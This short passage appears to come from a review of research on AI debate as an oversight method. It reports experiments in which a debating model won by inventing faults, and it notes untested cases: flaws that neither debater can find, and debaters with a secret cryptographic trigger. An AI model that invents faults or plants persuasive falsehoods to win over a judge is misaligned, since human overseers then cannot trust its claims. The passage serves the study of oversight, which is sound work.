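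Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate made solutions more accurate, but the opponent won by inventing faults. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments tested whether a judge could recognise errors that the debaters could point out. None used an argument whose flaw neither debater could find, or a pair of debaters with a secret cryptographic trigger. Mathematics questions also suit debate unusually well, because a judge can sometimes work out the answer alone. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on questions without a definite answer.
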